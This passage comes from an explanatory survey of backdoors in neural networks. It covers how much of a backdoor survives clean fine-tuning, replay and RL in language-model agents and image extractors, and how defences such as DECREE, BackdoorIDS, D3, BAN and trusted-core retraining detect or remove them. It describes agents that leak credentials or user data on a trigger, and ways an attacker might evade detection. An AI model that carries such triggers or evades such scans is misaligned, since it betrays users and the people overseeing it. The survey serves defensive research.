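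Li, Song and colleagues measured what share of triggered texts from other classes the model assigned to the target class. At the low end of the usual range of learning rates, every backdoor they tested on film reviews worked. At five times that rate, the share was 12.0% for a BadNets backdoor and 18.0% for a version of Kurita and colleagues' attack, compared with 8.9% for a clean model, so little was left of either backdoor. The two backdoored classifiers still got 90.4% and 91.0% of ordinary reviews right, compared with 92.5% for the clean one.

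The same kind of backdoor survived much better in some other tests. BadNets backdoors scored 82.1% and 33.6% on two collections of emails at half that learning rate.

The researchers read a prediction from each layer of a fine-tuned model to find where fine-tuning weakens a backdoor. The trigger still worked in the early layers, and its effect weakened only in the top few, which fine-tuning changes most. A backdoor that extended into the early layers scored 56.5% on film reviews at the learning rate that nearly removed the other two backdoors. This pattern fits Ji and colleagues' speech experiments, in which fine-tuning often erased changes to the extractor's last layer.

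Placing a backdoor in the early layers helps it survive only if fine-tuning changes those layers little. Retraining any earlier layer was enough to remove Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor.

### Forgetting and replay

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* studies backdoors in models whose owners keep training them on new tasks. One experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with about 1.5 billion weights. The model classified film reviews, but when the trigger was present it apologized and refused. The developer first fine-tuned it on clean reviews. Afterward, the backdoor still worked every time, and the model classified 94.30% of ordinary reviews correctly.

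The developer then trained the model to solve maths problems and write short programs, in one of three ways:

| Training on the new tasks | Attack success | Accuracy on reviews | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, new tasks only | 67% | 80.83% | 46% | 45.80% |
| All weights, with replay of clean reviews | 100% | 87.79% | 41% | 46.20% |
| Part of the model frozen | 100% | 94.95% | 58.23% | 9.80% |

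Replay means mixing examples from a model's earlier training into the new data. Developers use it to prevent forgetting. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes adapting the open model Nemotron 3 Super while replaying some of its original training data and some text that the unmodified model generated.

When trained only on the new tasks, the model lost some of its accuracy on reviews, and its backdoor weakened. Replay restored about half of the lost accuracy and all of the lost attack success, although the replayed reviews contained no triggers. Freezing part of the model preserved both, but the model hardly learned to program. Methods that protect old knowledge can therefore protect a backdoor too. A developer who avoids them, hoping the model will forget the backdoor, may lose accuracy, and in this experiment the attack still worked two times in three without them.

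However, the researchers had designed this backdoor to last, and replay did not preserve all the others they tested. In a model with 0.5 billion weights, one backdoor's success rate fell from 91% to 15% while the developer trained on the new tasks with replay. Accuracy on reviews rose from 90.93% to 91.68%, so replay preserved the skill but not the backdoor. The same kind of backdoor fell from 77% to 29% in LLaMA3.2-1B. By the inner-product rule, replay strengthens a backdoor only if training on the old clean examples also lowers the backdoor loss, which evidently doesn't always happen.

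The study also included a backdoor written directly into the weights. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the backdoor's success rate was 53% at release, 54% after fine-tuning on clean reviews and 52% after the new tasks. Direct edits are therefore not always as fragile as the one in the traffic-sign network.

### From supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

In October 2026, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* tracked a backdoor through SFT and RL. The models were agents that fix software bugs. When the trigger appeared in the text of a task or in code they were reading, they ran a command that uploaded a credentials file to the attacker. The developer trained each model on 5,000 clean records of successful repairs, then used RL on 1,600 repair tasks with rewards based on how good the fix was. The attack success rate is the share of 100 triggered situations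 in which the agent issued the command.

| Model | At release | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed most of the attack's success, and RL left the rest almost unchanged. Even a 7% success rate is dangerous if the attacker can try many times. The researchers also built a version of the backdoor designed to withstand this training, and in the 7-billion-parameter model it still worked 74% of the time after SFT and 76% after RL.

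The largest model's backdoor would have been easy to notice, because the model solved only 6.7% of a standard set of repair tasks after the attack, down from 33.7%. A developer who knew how well such a model should perform would probably have rejected it.

RL may disturb a backdoor less than SFT does because it changes the model less overall. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that models trained with RL kept more of their earlier abilities than models that did equally well on the new task after SFT. RL tended to find solutions that stayed close to the original model's behaviour. The study did not cover backdoors, though, and the agent experiment has a simpler explanation. Its RL stage had 150 steps, at no more than a hundredth of the learning rate used for 3,000 steps of SFT, so the weights could not change much.

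Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, also found that RL left a backdoor in place. Their agent handled customer requests for a shop and leaked user data when the trigger appeared. Three passes of RL over 200 clean tasks raised its task success from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. Boisvert and colleagues correctly explain that a reward for completing the task doesn't discourage a leak if the agent can leak the data and still complete the task. But the training tasks also contained no triggers, so even a reward that penalised leaks would rarely have applied the penalty.

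RL can also make a backdoor stronger. In a second version of the software experiment, with different training data, the backdoor's success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51% to 70% during RL when the trigger came at the earliest possible point. The researchers don't know why, or whether the increase would happen again. The effect can be much larger when the faulty act itself earns reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026), RL raised the success rate from at most 0.2% to between 40% and 98% on the kinds of input used in training.

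### Which backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning

The two agent studies had different results for SFT. In Boisvert and colleagues' study, attack success stayed above 90% after the developer fine-tuned on up to 5,000 clean examples, and at 100% in a similar test with web-browsing agents. In the other study, on software agents, it fell to 20% or less. The studies used different tasks, models and training. The backdoors may also have differed in strength, since Boisvert and colleagues planted theirs with a very large share of poisoned examples.

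The software study tested the effect of strength by making variants of one backdoored model. It measured strength by how low the backdoor loss was at release. Among variants whose clean and backdoor gradients were about equally compatible, the weakest backdoors scored 23% after SFT and the strongest up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, backdoors generally survived better when the clean gradient pointed more in the direction of the backdoor gradient, as the inner-product rule predicts. These comparisons are approximate, because changing one property also changed the other a little.

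A developer can't judge strength in this sense from the attack success rate, even if they know the trigger, because a backdoor may already work every time while its loss is still falling. This may explain a result in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers used three mixtures of poisoned and clean data to plant a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. All three versions worked almost every time at first, but they faded at different speeds during further training on clean data. With only three cases, the researchers draw no conclusion about the cause.

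The developer's data matter too. When the software researchers continued SFT on the same 5,000 records, doubling the number of training steps, the attack's success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model fell only from 20% to 17%. Ji and colleagues saw a similar plateau in image networks. When the software researchers switched to new records, the rate fell to 2% over a similar number of steps. The new records came from failed repairs, however, so the comparison doesn't show that the rate fell because they were new.

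### What remains after the behaviour is gone

A backdoor can stop working while the model still recognises the trigger, as in the Swedish traffic-sign system. Huang, Puri and colleagues looked for this effect in Qwen3-8B in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026). They took agents with one backdoor and fine-tuned them to respond to a second trigger, in 115 combinations.

They report that this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In 19 cases, the old trigger now set off the new behaviour. Another 10 backdoors partly survived, and 15 remained intact. These 44 cases are 38% of 115, which would put the erased share nearer 62%. By either figure, erasure was the most common result but far from certain.

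The 19 rerouted cases show that a trigger can outlast the behaviour it was first tied to. Huang and colleagues also examined an agent after further training had restored its normal answers. They estimated which words the activity in each layer made more likely, and found traces of the original trigger's effect in the middle layers. They give only one example, so it's unclear how common such traces are or whether they would make the backdoor easier to revive.

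### Size

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that larger language models are more vulnerable. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on the same amount of text, with the same small share of poisoned documents. Each model then went through clean SFT, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then RL, to become an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script.

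Hu and colleagues gave each model about a thousand triggered requests, tried each request 32 times, and counted it as a success if the agent produced the malicious command at least once. After all the training, the success rates were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, from the smallest model to the largest. With a different trigger, the rates were much lower, at 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%, but still rose with model size.

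Counting a success if any of 32 tries sets off the backdoor makes sense for an attacker who gets many chances, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. If the tries were independent and every request were equally likely to set it off, the first three rates would correspond to about 0.4%, 2.3% and 7.9% per try. The real averages could be higher, since some requests may set it off much more often than others.

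Clean training did little to remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after training on pairs of answers and 92.7% after RL. The rate was low before SFT, but the test used a chat format that the model learned only during SFT.

This also makes the effect of size hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. But the test couldn't properly measure the backdoor's strength before SFT, so pretraining may have planted a stronger backdoor in the larger models. The larger models were also more capable in general, as in Carlini and Terzis's image experiments.

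The results cover only three model sizes, all far smaller than the leading models, and one fixed command. They also vary between runs. With the second trigger, one of the three runs of the largest model scored 20.0%, about twice the average. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks at every size, so the damage was no better hidden in larger models.

Other studies of language models measure different effects of size, and their results don't all point the same way:

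| Study | Weights, in billions | What the result measures | Result, smallest model to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, first trigger | 0.6, 1.7, 4 | Success after all training, at least once in 32 tries | 13.1%, 51.9%, 92.7% |
| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | 0.6 to 13 | Whether a fixed number of poisoned documents plants a backdoor | Yes at every size |
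| Boisvert and colleagues | 3, 7, 14, 32 | Success just after planting | 47.0%, 99.7%, 99.7%, 99.7% |
| *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* | 3, 7, 30 | Success after SFT, from 100% at release | 8%, 20%, 7% |
| *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, BadNets backdoor | 0.5, 1.5 | Success after clean fine-tuning, from 100% and 46% | 70%, 0% |

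Boisvert and colleagues found the smallest model harder to attack and no difference among the rest, which looks like a threshold, as in Carlini and Terzis. In the fixed-number study, the same number of poisoned documents still worked on the larger models, even though they trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. That study's backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which may be easier to learn than a specific command, and the researchers tested it before any SFT or RL.

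The last two rows bear more directly on survival, and in neither did the backdoor survive better in the larger model. The 30-billion-parameter model retained no more of its backdoor than the 3-billion one, but the two come from different families, so size wasn't the only difference. The BadNets backdoor disappeared from the larger of the two Qwen2.5 models, but it had been much weaker there from the start. Larger language models may be easier to poison in some settings, but these experiments don't show that their backdoors last longer after retraining.

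## Checking a reused extractor and removing a backdoor

Clean retraining removes only some backdoors, so a developer who isn't sure an extractor is safe needs a way to check it. Measuring accuracy on ordinary images reveals little, because a poisoned extractor gives those images nearly the same features as a clean one. The backdoor in Ji and colleagues' skin lesion system lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. On a test set of 1,000 images, the measured accuracy of a classifier that is right 77% of the time varies by about 1.3 points by chance. That variation would hide the loss even from a developer who had a clean extractor for comparison.

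### Searching the extractor for a trigger

Tools for finding backdoors in ordinary classifiers usually work class by class. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for the smallest pattern that turns images of other classes into a given class. It flags a backdoor if one class's pattern is far smaller than the rest, which corresponds to a score above 2. Feng and colleagues ran it on three classifiers they had built on one poisoned extractor, whose backdoor targeted the digit one. The house-number classifier scored 2.18, but the classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs, which have no class for that digit, scored 1.23 and 1.49. A second tool, ABS, also caught only the house-number classifier.

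The other two classifiers still contain the poisoned extractor. A developer could discover this by testing classifiers only if they guessed the attacker's task and built a classifier for it.

Feng and colleagues therefore designed DECREE (2023), which examines the extractor directly. It needs no labels, no classifier and no knowledge of the target. DECREE adds one pattern to a batch of images, computes their features and adjusts the pattern to solve this problem:

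minimise the size of the pattern, subject to: average of cos(f(x′), f(z′)) > 0.99

Here x′ and z′ are any two images in the batch with the pattern added, and cos is the cosine similarity of their features. Some pattern of this kind exists for every extractor, because a pattern that covers the whole picture makes all the images identical. The pattern has to be large for a clean extractor, but a small one is enough for a poisoned extractor because it already maps triggered images to one small region. DECREE divides the size of the pattern it finds by the largest possible size and flags the extractor if the result is below 0.1.

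Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 poisoned extractors and 111 clean ones. It flagged 330 of the poisoned ones and two of the clean ones. The three it missed were versions of CLIP whose target was a caption instead of a picture. Several captions can describe the same target, which probably spreads the triggered features out a little.

These results are very good, but the test used strong backdoors. When the target was a picture, Feng and colleagues kept only extractors whose backdoor worked at least 99% of the time. False alarms also matter more in practice than in the test. If one in a thousand public extractors were poisoned, DECREE would flag that one and about 18 of the 999 clean ones, assuming the same false alarm rate as in the test. Both false alarms in the test came from small ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR10, so the rate may be lower for other extractors.

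DECREE normally uses a small part of the extractor's original training data, which a developer may not have, but other images seem to work too. When Feng and colleagues gave it images from a different dataset, it still separated clean from poisoned extractors trained on CIFAR10. They also scanned CLIP without access to its original training data. Scanning a small extractor takes 15 to 20 seconds.

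DECREE looks for one pattern that gives many images similar features, so it can miss backdoors that work differently. Feng and colleagues found that it may fail when the trigger covers the whole picture or the attack is weak, and it does not handle text triggers. It should also miss the single-input triggers of Ji and colleagues, which have no shared pattern, but none of the studies covered here tested this.

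An attacker who knew about DECREE could evade it, but the backdoor would work less often. In a test on one extractor, the smallest pattern measured 0.14, above the threshold, while the attack success rate in a downstream classifier fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. The attacker wants triggered images to land close to the target, which also puts them close to each other, and DECREE detects that clustering. Spreading the images out makes the backdoor harder to detect, but some of them then land too far from the target for the attack to work.

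*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a backdoor can stay inactive until someone adapts the model. Passing a test on the released extractor therefore does not rule out a backdoor, and developers need to test the adapted model too.

### Examining images as they arrive

A developer can also leave the extractor unchanged and check each image before acting on the prediction. *BackdoorIDS*, from March 2026, does this using only the image and the extractor. It relies on the trigger affecting the features more than the rest of the image does. While the trigger works, covering other parts of the image hardly changes the features. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the features jump to those of the real subject. With an ordinary image, the features change gradually as more of it is covered.

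The method divides the image into 256 squares and covers them one at a time in random order. It computes the features after each step and stops when three quarters of the squares are covered, because even ordinary features change sharply after that. It then measures how far apart the first five sets of features are, multiplies that distance by a fixed factor, and uses the result to group all the sets. If they form more than one group, the method flags the image.

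The table shows the results for five systems. Attack success after the check is the share of triggered images that pass the check and set off the backdoor. Clean accuracy counts a flagged ordinary image as an error.

| Attack and system | Triggered images caught | Ordinary images flagged | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, house numbers | 95.78% | 17.38% | 99.48%, 4.53% | 79.11%, 65.69% |
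| Drupe, traffic signs | 82.75% | 19.18% | 83.05%, 7.59% | 74.99%, 55.95% |
| BadCLIP, ImageNet, ResNet-50 version | 93.08% | 28.38% | 99.61%, 6.92% | 57.48%, 42.49% |
| BadCLIP, ImageNet, transformer version | 95.84% | 25.76% | 99.99%, 4.12% | 61.39%, 46.92% |
| BadVision, image captions | 97.00% | 23.78% | 99.00%, 3.00% | 85.30, 68.68 (caption quality score) |

The check stops most attacks, but it also flags between a sixth and more than a quarter of ordinary images. In these tests, 5% of the images carried a trigger, so out of 1,000 house-number pictures, the method would correctly flag about 48 and wrongly flag about 165. Triggers would normally be much rarer, so nearly every alarm would be false. A hospital might accept this if a doctor looked at each flagged scan anyway, but a driverless car could not ignore a fifth of the traffic signs it passed.

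The reported accuracy of 55.95% on traffic signs after the check is probably too low. In a breakdown of the same test, 9,860 of the 11,998 ordinary signs passed the check, and the classifier got 78.03% of those right, which is about 64% of all the ordinary signs. In the same breakdown, the triggers the method missed were less dangerous than those it caught, setting off the backdoor 49% of the time compared with 90%.

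Earlier methods of this kind need more from the user or work in fewer settings. *DeDe*, which trains a second network on other images, caught 89.01% of triggered house numbers but only 7% of triggered pictures in the captioning test. *BackdoorIDS*, however, stopped working on the transformer version of CLIP when the images were heavily compressed. It also has to compute features for almost 200 altered copies of every image. Running these in parallel keeps the delay to about 0.03 seconds for a small network, but the captioning system took 13.1 seconds per image instead of 9.9.

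### Why ordinary fine-tuning is a weak remedy

Checking incoming images does not remove the backdoor. To remove it, a developer has to change the weights, and plain fine-tuning on clean data is unreliable. Two studies, one by Wei and colleagues and the other by Xu, Liu and colleagues (*BAN*, 2024), tested fine-tuning on complete CIFAR10 classifiers, using clean images equal to 5% of the training set. Afterwards, the average attack success rate was still 38.86% over seven backdoors in one study and 38.76% over five in the other.

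Results varied widely around those averages. The success rate of a BadNets backdoor fell to 1.48% in Wei and colleagues' test but only to 87.81% in Xu and colleagues'. Xu and colleagues deliberately used a low learning rate, which may explain part of the gap. A backdoor called Blended, whose trigger faintly covers the whole picture, survived in both tests, with success rates of 96.11% and 99.99%. Fine-tuning a suspect network could therefore remove the backdoor or barely weaken it, and clean accuracy would be similar either way.

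### Pruning silent units

One remedy is to delete the units that clean data don't activate. These units get little gradient, so fine-tuning tends to leave them unchanged, but a developer can find them by running clean data through the network. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues recorded the average output of each unit in the last convolutional layer, deleted the least active units first and stopped when clean accuracy had dropped by 4%. Attack success fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The backdoors failed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's units had been deleted, so the ordinary tasks needed only a small part of the layer.

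Pruning alone fails against an attacker who expects it. When the attacker had built the face network to withstand pruning, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the backdoor stopped working. For spoken digits, pruning until attack success fell to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% when the attacker hadn't planned for pruning.

Liu and colleagues therefore pruned first and then fine-tuned. Fine-tuning recovers the accuracy lost to pruning, and it can change backdoor weights in units that clean images also use. The combination reduced attack success to 2% or less for faces and digits, whether or not the attacker expected pruning. It was less effective against the untargeted traffic-sign attack, where success rates for the two kinds of attacker were still 28.8% and 36.6%. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points.

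The method does much worse on later backdoors. When Wei and colleagues tried it on their seven attacks, the attacks still succeeded 52.31% of the time on average, more often than after fine-tuning alone. Blended still worked 99.26% of the time. We would expect this if those backdoors rely on units that ordinary images also activate. Pruning would then remove the wrong units, and the fine-tuning that follows would have the same weakness as fine-tuning alone.

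### Moving the weights further

Because fine-tuning often stops too early, Wei and colleagues' remedy, D3, makes distance from the starting weights the goal. In its basic form, it looks for weights θ that solve

maximise distance(θ, θ₀), subject to: clean loss at θ ≤ ε

where θ₀ stands for the weights as the developer received them and ε is the largest clean loss the developer will accept. In practice, D3 adds a penalty when the clean loss goes above ε.

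D3 also holds the overall length of the weights fixed, because moving them far from their starting point isn't enough to remove the backdoor. In the two-weight classifier from the section on clean training, the weights start at (1, 4), and the 4 holds the backdoor. Clean images don't constrain the second weight, so without the fixed length, training could move the weights far away by raising the second to 10, which would make the backdoor stronger. With the length fixed, if the first weight has to stay at 1 or more to keep the clean loss down, the farthest point is (1, −4). The trigger then no longer makes a melanoma look benign, but it does make a mole look malignant, so in this tiny example the method reverses the trigger's effect instead of erasing it.

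D3 measures the distance in only part of the network, because moving every layer far from its starting point could make the network overfit a small clean data set. The table compares D3 with the simpler methods on five of the attacks Wei and colleagues tested. Each figure is the share of triggered images that the classifier wrongly puts in the target class.

| Backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning | D3 |
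|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.03% | 1.48% | 57.13% | 0.74% |
| Blended | 99.92% | 96.11% | 99.26% | 0.22% |
| WaNet | 89.73% | 17.10% | 1.09% | 0.04% |
| LF | 99.28% | 78.44% | 98.97% | 1.31% |
| Input-aware | 98.26% | 1.72% | 0.04% | 0.06% |

D3 lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.2 points on these five and raised it on two of them. It worked with 2,500 computer-generated images in place of real ones, which would help a developer who has little trustworthy data. It also worked when the attacker had prepared the network to resist fine-tuning. In the hardest of those tests, the Blended attack still succeeded 82.17% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 2.74% after D3.

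### Training under noise

Xu and colleagues' method, BAN, detects a backdoor from the network's behavior on clean images. It multiplies each unit's weights and constant by a number close to 1, choosing the numbers to make the network perform as badly as possible on clean data. A poisoned network's mistakes then tend to fall in the target class, rather than spreading over many classes as a clean network's do, because the changes partly activate the backdoor without the trigger.

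The developer then trains the network to classify clean images correctly both with and without the noise:

loss = L(w) + 0.5 × L(w with noise)

where L is the usual loss on clean images with correct labels. Under noise, clean images produce errors that run through the backdoor's units, so those units finally get a useful gradient.

The noise can't affect every backdoor. In the two-weight classifier, the second input is exactly 0 on clean images, so multiplying its weight by 1.1 or 0.9 doesn't change the output on them. The method needs units that clean images activate slightly, or that noise elsewhere in the network can activate. Real networks evidently often have such units. On five CIFAR10 backdoors, the average attack success rate fell from 99.32% to 2.21%, and the rate for Blended fell to 4.10%. Xu and colleagues don't define the rate, but many of their figures are well under 10%, so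 they must leave out images that already belonged to the target class.

Average clean accuracy fell from 93.80% to 92.43%. It fell more, by 3.0 to 8.5 points, on two harder data sets with 200 classes each. On those two, plain fine-tuning removed the same backdoors nearly as well and lost about as much accuracy, so most of the loss probably comes from retraining on few images rather than from the noise.

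A further limitation for anyone reusing an extractor is that D3 and BAN were tested on complete classifiers that kept their original classes. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, D3 pushed the final linear layers away from their starting values, but a developer building a new system discards those layers. If the extractor gives a triggered melanoma the features of a mole, no change to the head can separate the two. A developer could apply either method to the extractor's own layers, but these experiments don't show how well that would work or how much useful knowledge the extractor would lose.

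### When neither the extractor nor the data can be trusted

Most of these remedies also assume that the developer has clean data and can train the whole network. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) drops both assumptions. In its setting, the user downloads an extractor, collects labelled images from sources they can't verify, and has a computer that can train only a small part of the network. The extractor may carry a backdoor, the images may contain one, or both may share a trigger because they came from one dishonest supplier. The user doesn't know which case applies and has no separate set of clean images.

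Existing defences did badly under these conditions. Some try to find doctored images by looking for outliers in the features. Doctored images form a separate cluster when the user trains the whole network on doctored data, but they mix with the clean ones when only the head changes. Zhang and colleagues tried six such methods on two attacks. The method that was best at finding doctored images caught 72% of them in one attack and none in the other. When the user trained a new head without the images each method had flagged, the attack still worked at least 39% of the time.

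Other defences are based on the assumption that a network learns a backdoor faster than the real task, so they suppress whatever it learns first. With a pretrained extractor, the head learns both quickly and sometimes learns the real task first. In one traffic-sign test, a method of this kind set aside the 392 images the network had learned most easily, but none of them was doctored. Treating them as suspect lowered accuracy from 77.51% to 46.70%, and the attack still succeeded 64.92% of the time.

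A third approach removes channels (groups of units that apply the same filter) whose weights allow unusually large changes in output. This works when a backdoor is trained into a network from scratch, because those channels tend to be the ones that respond to the trigger. Zhang and colleagues found no reliable link between such weights and the trigger response in a poisoned extractor. As they removed more channels, accuracy and attack success fell together.

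All these methods try to recognise what is poisoned, and poison can take many forms. Zhang and colleagues start from the other end. They look for a few images that are almost certainly clean, and build outwards from this trusted core. Their method has four stages:

1. **Choosing the first images.** The user trains a head on all the data and records how each image looks to several layers of the network. Within each class, the method keeps images that belong to the largest cluster in every layer. From these it picks the 1% whose nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer. This assumes that doctored images are a minority of their class and that they shift position as they pass through the network.
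2. **Adding more images.** The user trains the head to give the trusted images wrong labels while it fits the remaining data. This spoils what the head had learned about ordinary features, so clean images become hard to fit. Doctored images stay easy, because the trigger alone predicts their label. The hardest images join the trusted set, and the process repeats until the set holds a tenth or a fifth of the data.
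3. **Sorting the extractor's channels.** The user first makes the extractor worse at the task by changing only the layers that rescale its signals. The method then learns how much to use each channel in order to recover accuracy on the trusted images. It keeps the roughly 90% of channels that help most and resets the rest to random values.
4. **Retraining.** The user trains a new head and the reset channels on the trusted images, and gradually adds images that the new model already classifies well. Towards the end, it favours images that a temporary model finds hard to learn from the untrusted data, since doctored images are usually easy. Training stops when 90% of the data are in use.

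The second stage uses a training technique from a method that looks for doctored images among the easiest ones. With a frozen extractor, the easy images are a mixture of clean and doctored, but the hardest are almost all clean. This makes it possible to find some clean images, which is a more modest goal than finding every doctored one.

The first stage selected no doctored images in 212 of 225 tests. When the trusted set had grown to a fifth of the data, the worst of 35 combinations of attack and data set left 22 doctored images in it, out of 14,651.

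### How well the trusted core works

The table shows five tests in which only the extractor was poisoned. Zhang and colleagues measure attack success on triggered images from outside the target class. In the middle column, the user runs all four stages without knowing that the data are clean. In the last column, the user knows the data are clean, so the method only has to sort the extractor's channels before training on all the data.

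| Attack: extractor trained on, new task | No defence: accuracy, attack success | Data not trusted | Data known to be clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder: CIFAR10, objects (STL10) | 76.58%, 98.51% | 55.23%, 4.29% | 76.26%, 0.90% |
| BadEncoder: CIFAR10, traffic signs | 80.77%, 99.63% | 90.86%, 3.90% | 90.07%, 0.43% |
| BadEncoder: STL10, CIFAR10 | 70.57%, 98.93% | 60.65%, 5.22% | 66.59%, 2.92% |
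| CTRL: CIFAR10, CIFAR10 | 75.31%, 44.90% | 56.66%, 3.07% | 62.42%, 0.74% |
| CorruptEncoder: ImageNet, ten ImageNet classes | 82.35%, 58.46% | 72.82%, 1.03% | 84.53%, 0.36% |

The attack success rate stayed below 7% in all 17 tests of this kind. It stayed below 10% when only the data were doctored, or when the data and the extractor carried the same trigger. When one attacker targeted the extractor and another independently targeted the data, each attack's success rate was usually below 10%.

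The effect on accuracy is more mixed than Zhang and colleagues suggest. Accuracy rose in nine of the 17 tests, and all nine were on traffic signs or house numbers. It fell by between 4 and 21 points in the other eight. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy improves in most cases and attribute the losses on STL10 to its small size of 5,000 training images. But three of the eight losses were on CIFAR10, which has 50,000, so scarce data can't be the whole explanation.

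The accuracy gains also may not all come from removing the backdoor. Only the head was trained in the undefended classifiers, while about a tenth of the extractor's channels were also retrained in the defended ones. House numbers and traffic signs look different from the pictures these extractors were trained on, so retraining part of the extractor would probably have raised accuracy even without a backdoor.

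The difference between the last two columns is the loss that comes from not trusting the data. On STL10, this is almost the entire loss. For a developer who is sure of their own images, the channel-sorting stage is a promising remedy for a poisoned extractor, although the CTRL test still lost almost 13 points.

The full procedure took about 18 minutes on CIFAR10 and used a little over 5 GB of graphics memory. It also worked on a vision transformer, reducing BadEncoder's success rate from 98.79% to 0.26%, though accuracy fell from 60.33% to 56.46%. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on language models or on CLIP without a trained head.

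The method's weak point is the core, the set of images it chooses first. When an attacker knew how the method chooses these images and had access to both the extractor and the data, the weakest trigger succeeded 5.65% of the time after the defence, and the strongest succeeded 92.52% of the time because 38 doctored images had entered the core.

The stopping point also matters. With one attack on CIFAR10, stopping at 90% of the data let in 13 doctored images and left attack success at 5.90%, while stopping at 95% let in 88 and raised attack success to 79.38%. Zhang and colleagues knew which images they had doctored, but a real user would have to choose a stopping point without that information. Stopping earlier also lowers accuracy, which fell from 87.35% to 82.26% with a stopping point of 85%.

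### What provenance can establish

A developer can also try to avoid poisoned extractors by checking where they come from. Zhang and colleagues describe three ways an extractor can be poisoned: a dishonest provider releases it with a backdoor, someone else adds a backdoor to a clean extractor and uploads the altered copy, or someone plants doctored examples in an honest provider's training data.

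A digital signature lets the developer detect an altered copy. The provider computes the signature from the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If even one weight has changed, the check fails. A successful check shows that the file is the one the key's holder signed, provided the developer has the right public key and nobody has stolen the secret one. The same check would also catch a tampered update to an extractor already in use.

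A valid signature doesn't show that the weights were safe when the provider signed them. A dishonest provider can sign an extractor it knows is poisoned, and an honest provider can unknowingly sign one that was poisoned by doctored training examples.

Choosing a reputable provider makes deliberate tampering less likely, but it protects less against doctored training data. Large extractors learn from more internet pictures than even a careful provider can inspect one by one, and Carlini and Terzis showed that a small number of doctored examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. The provider may also have started from someone else's model. A signature covers only the final weights, so the developer would need a separate record of each earlier step.

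Signatures are still useful alongside testing. If an independent laboratory scans an extractor and publishes the result with the file's signature, other developers can confirm that they have the same file instead of repeating the scan. If someone later finds a backdoor in that file, developers can identify which of their systems used it. But fine-tuning the extractor produces new weights, which neither the provider's signature nor the laboratory's scan covers.
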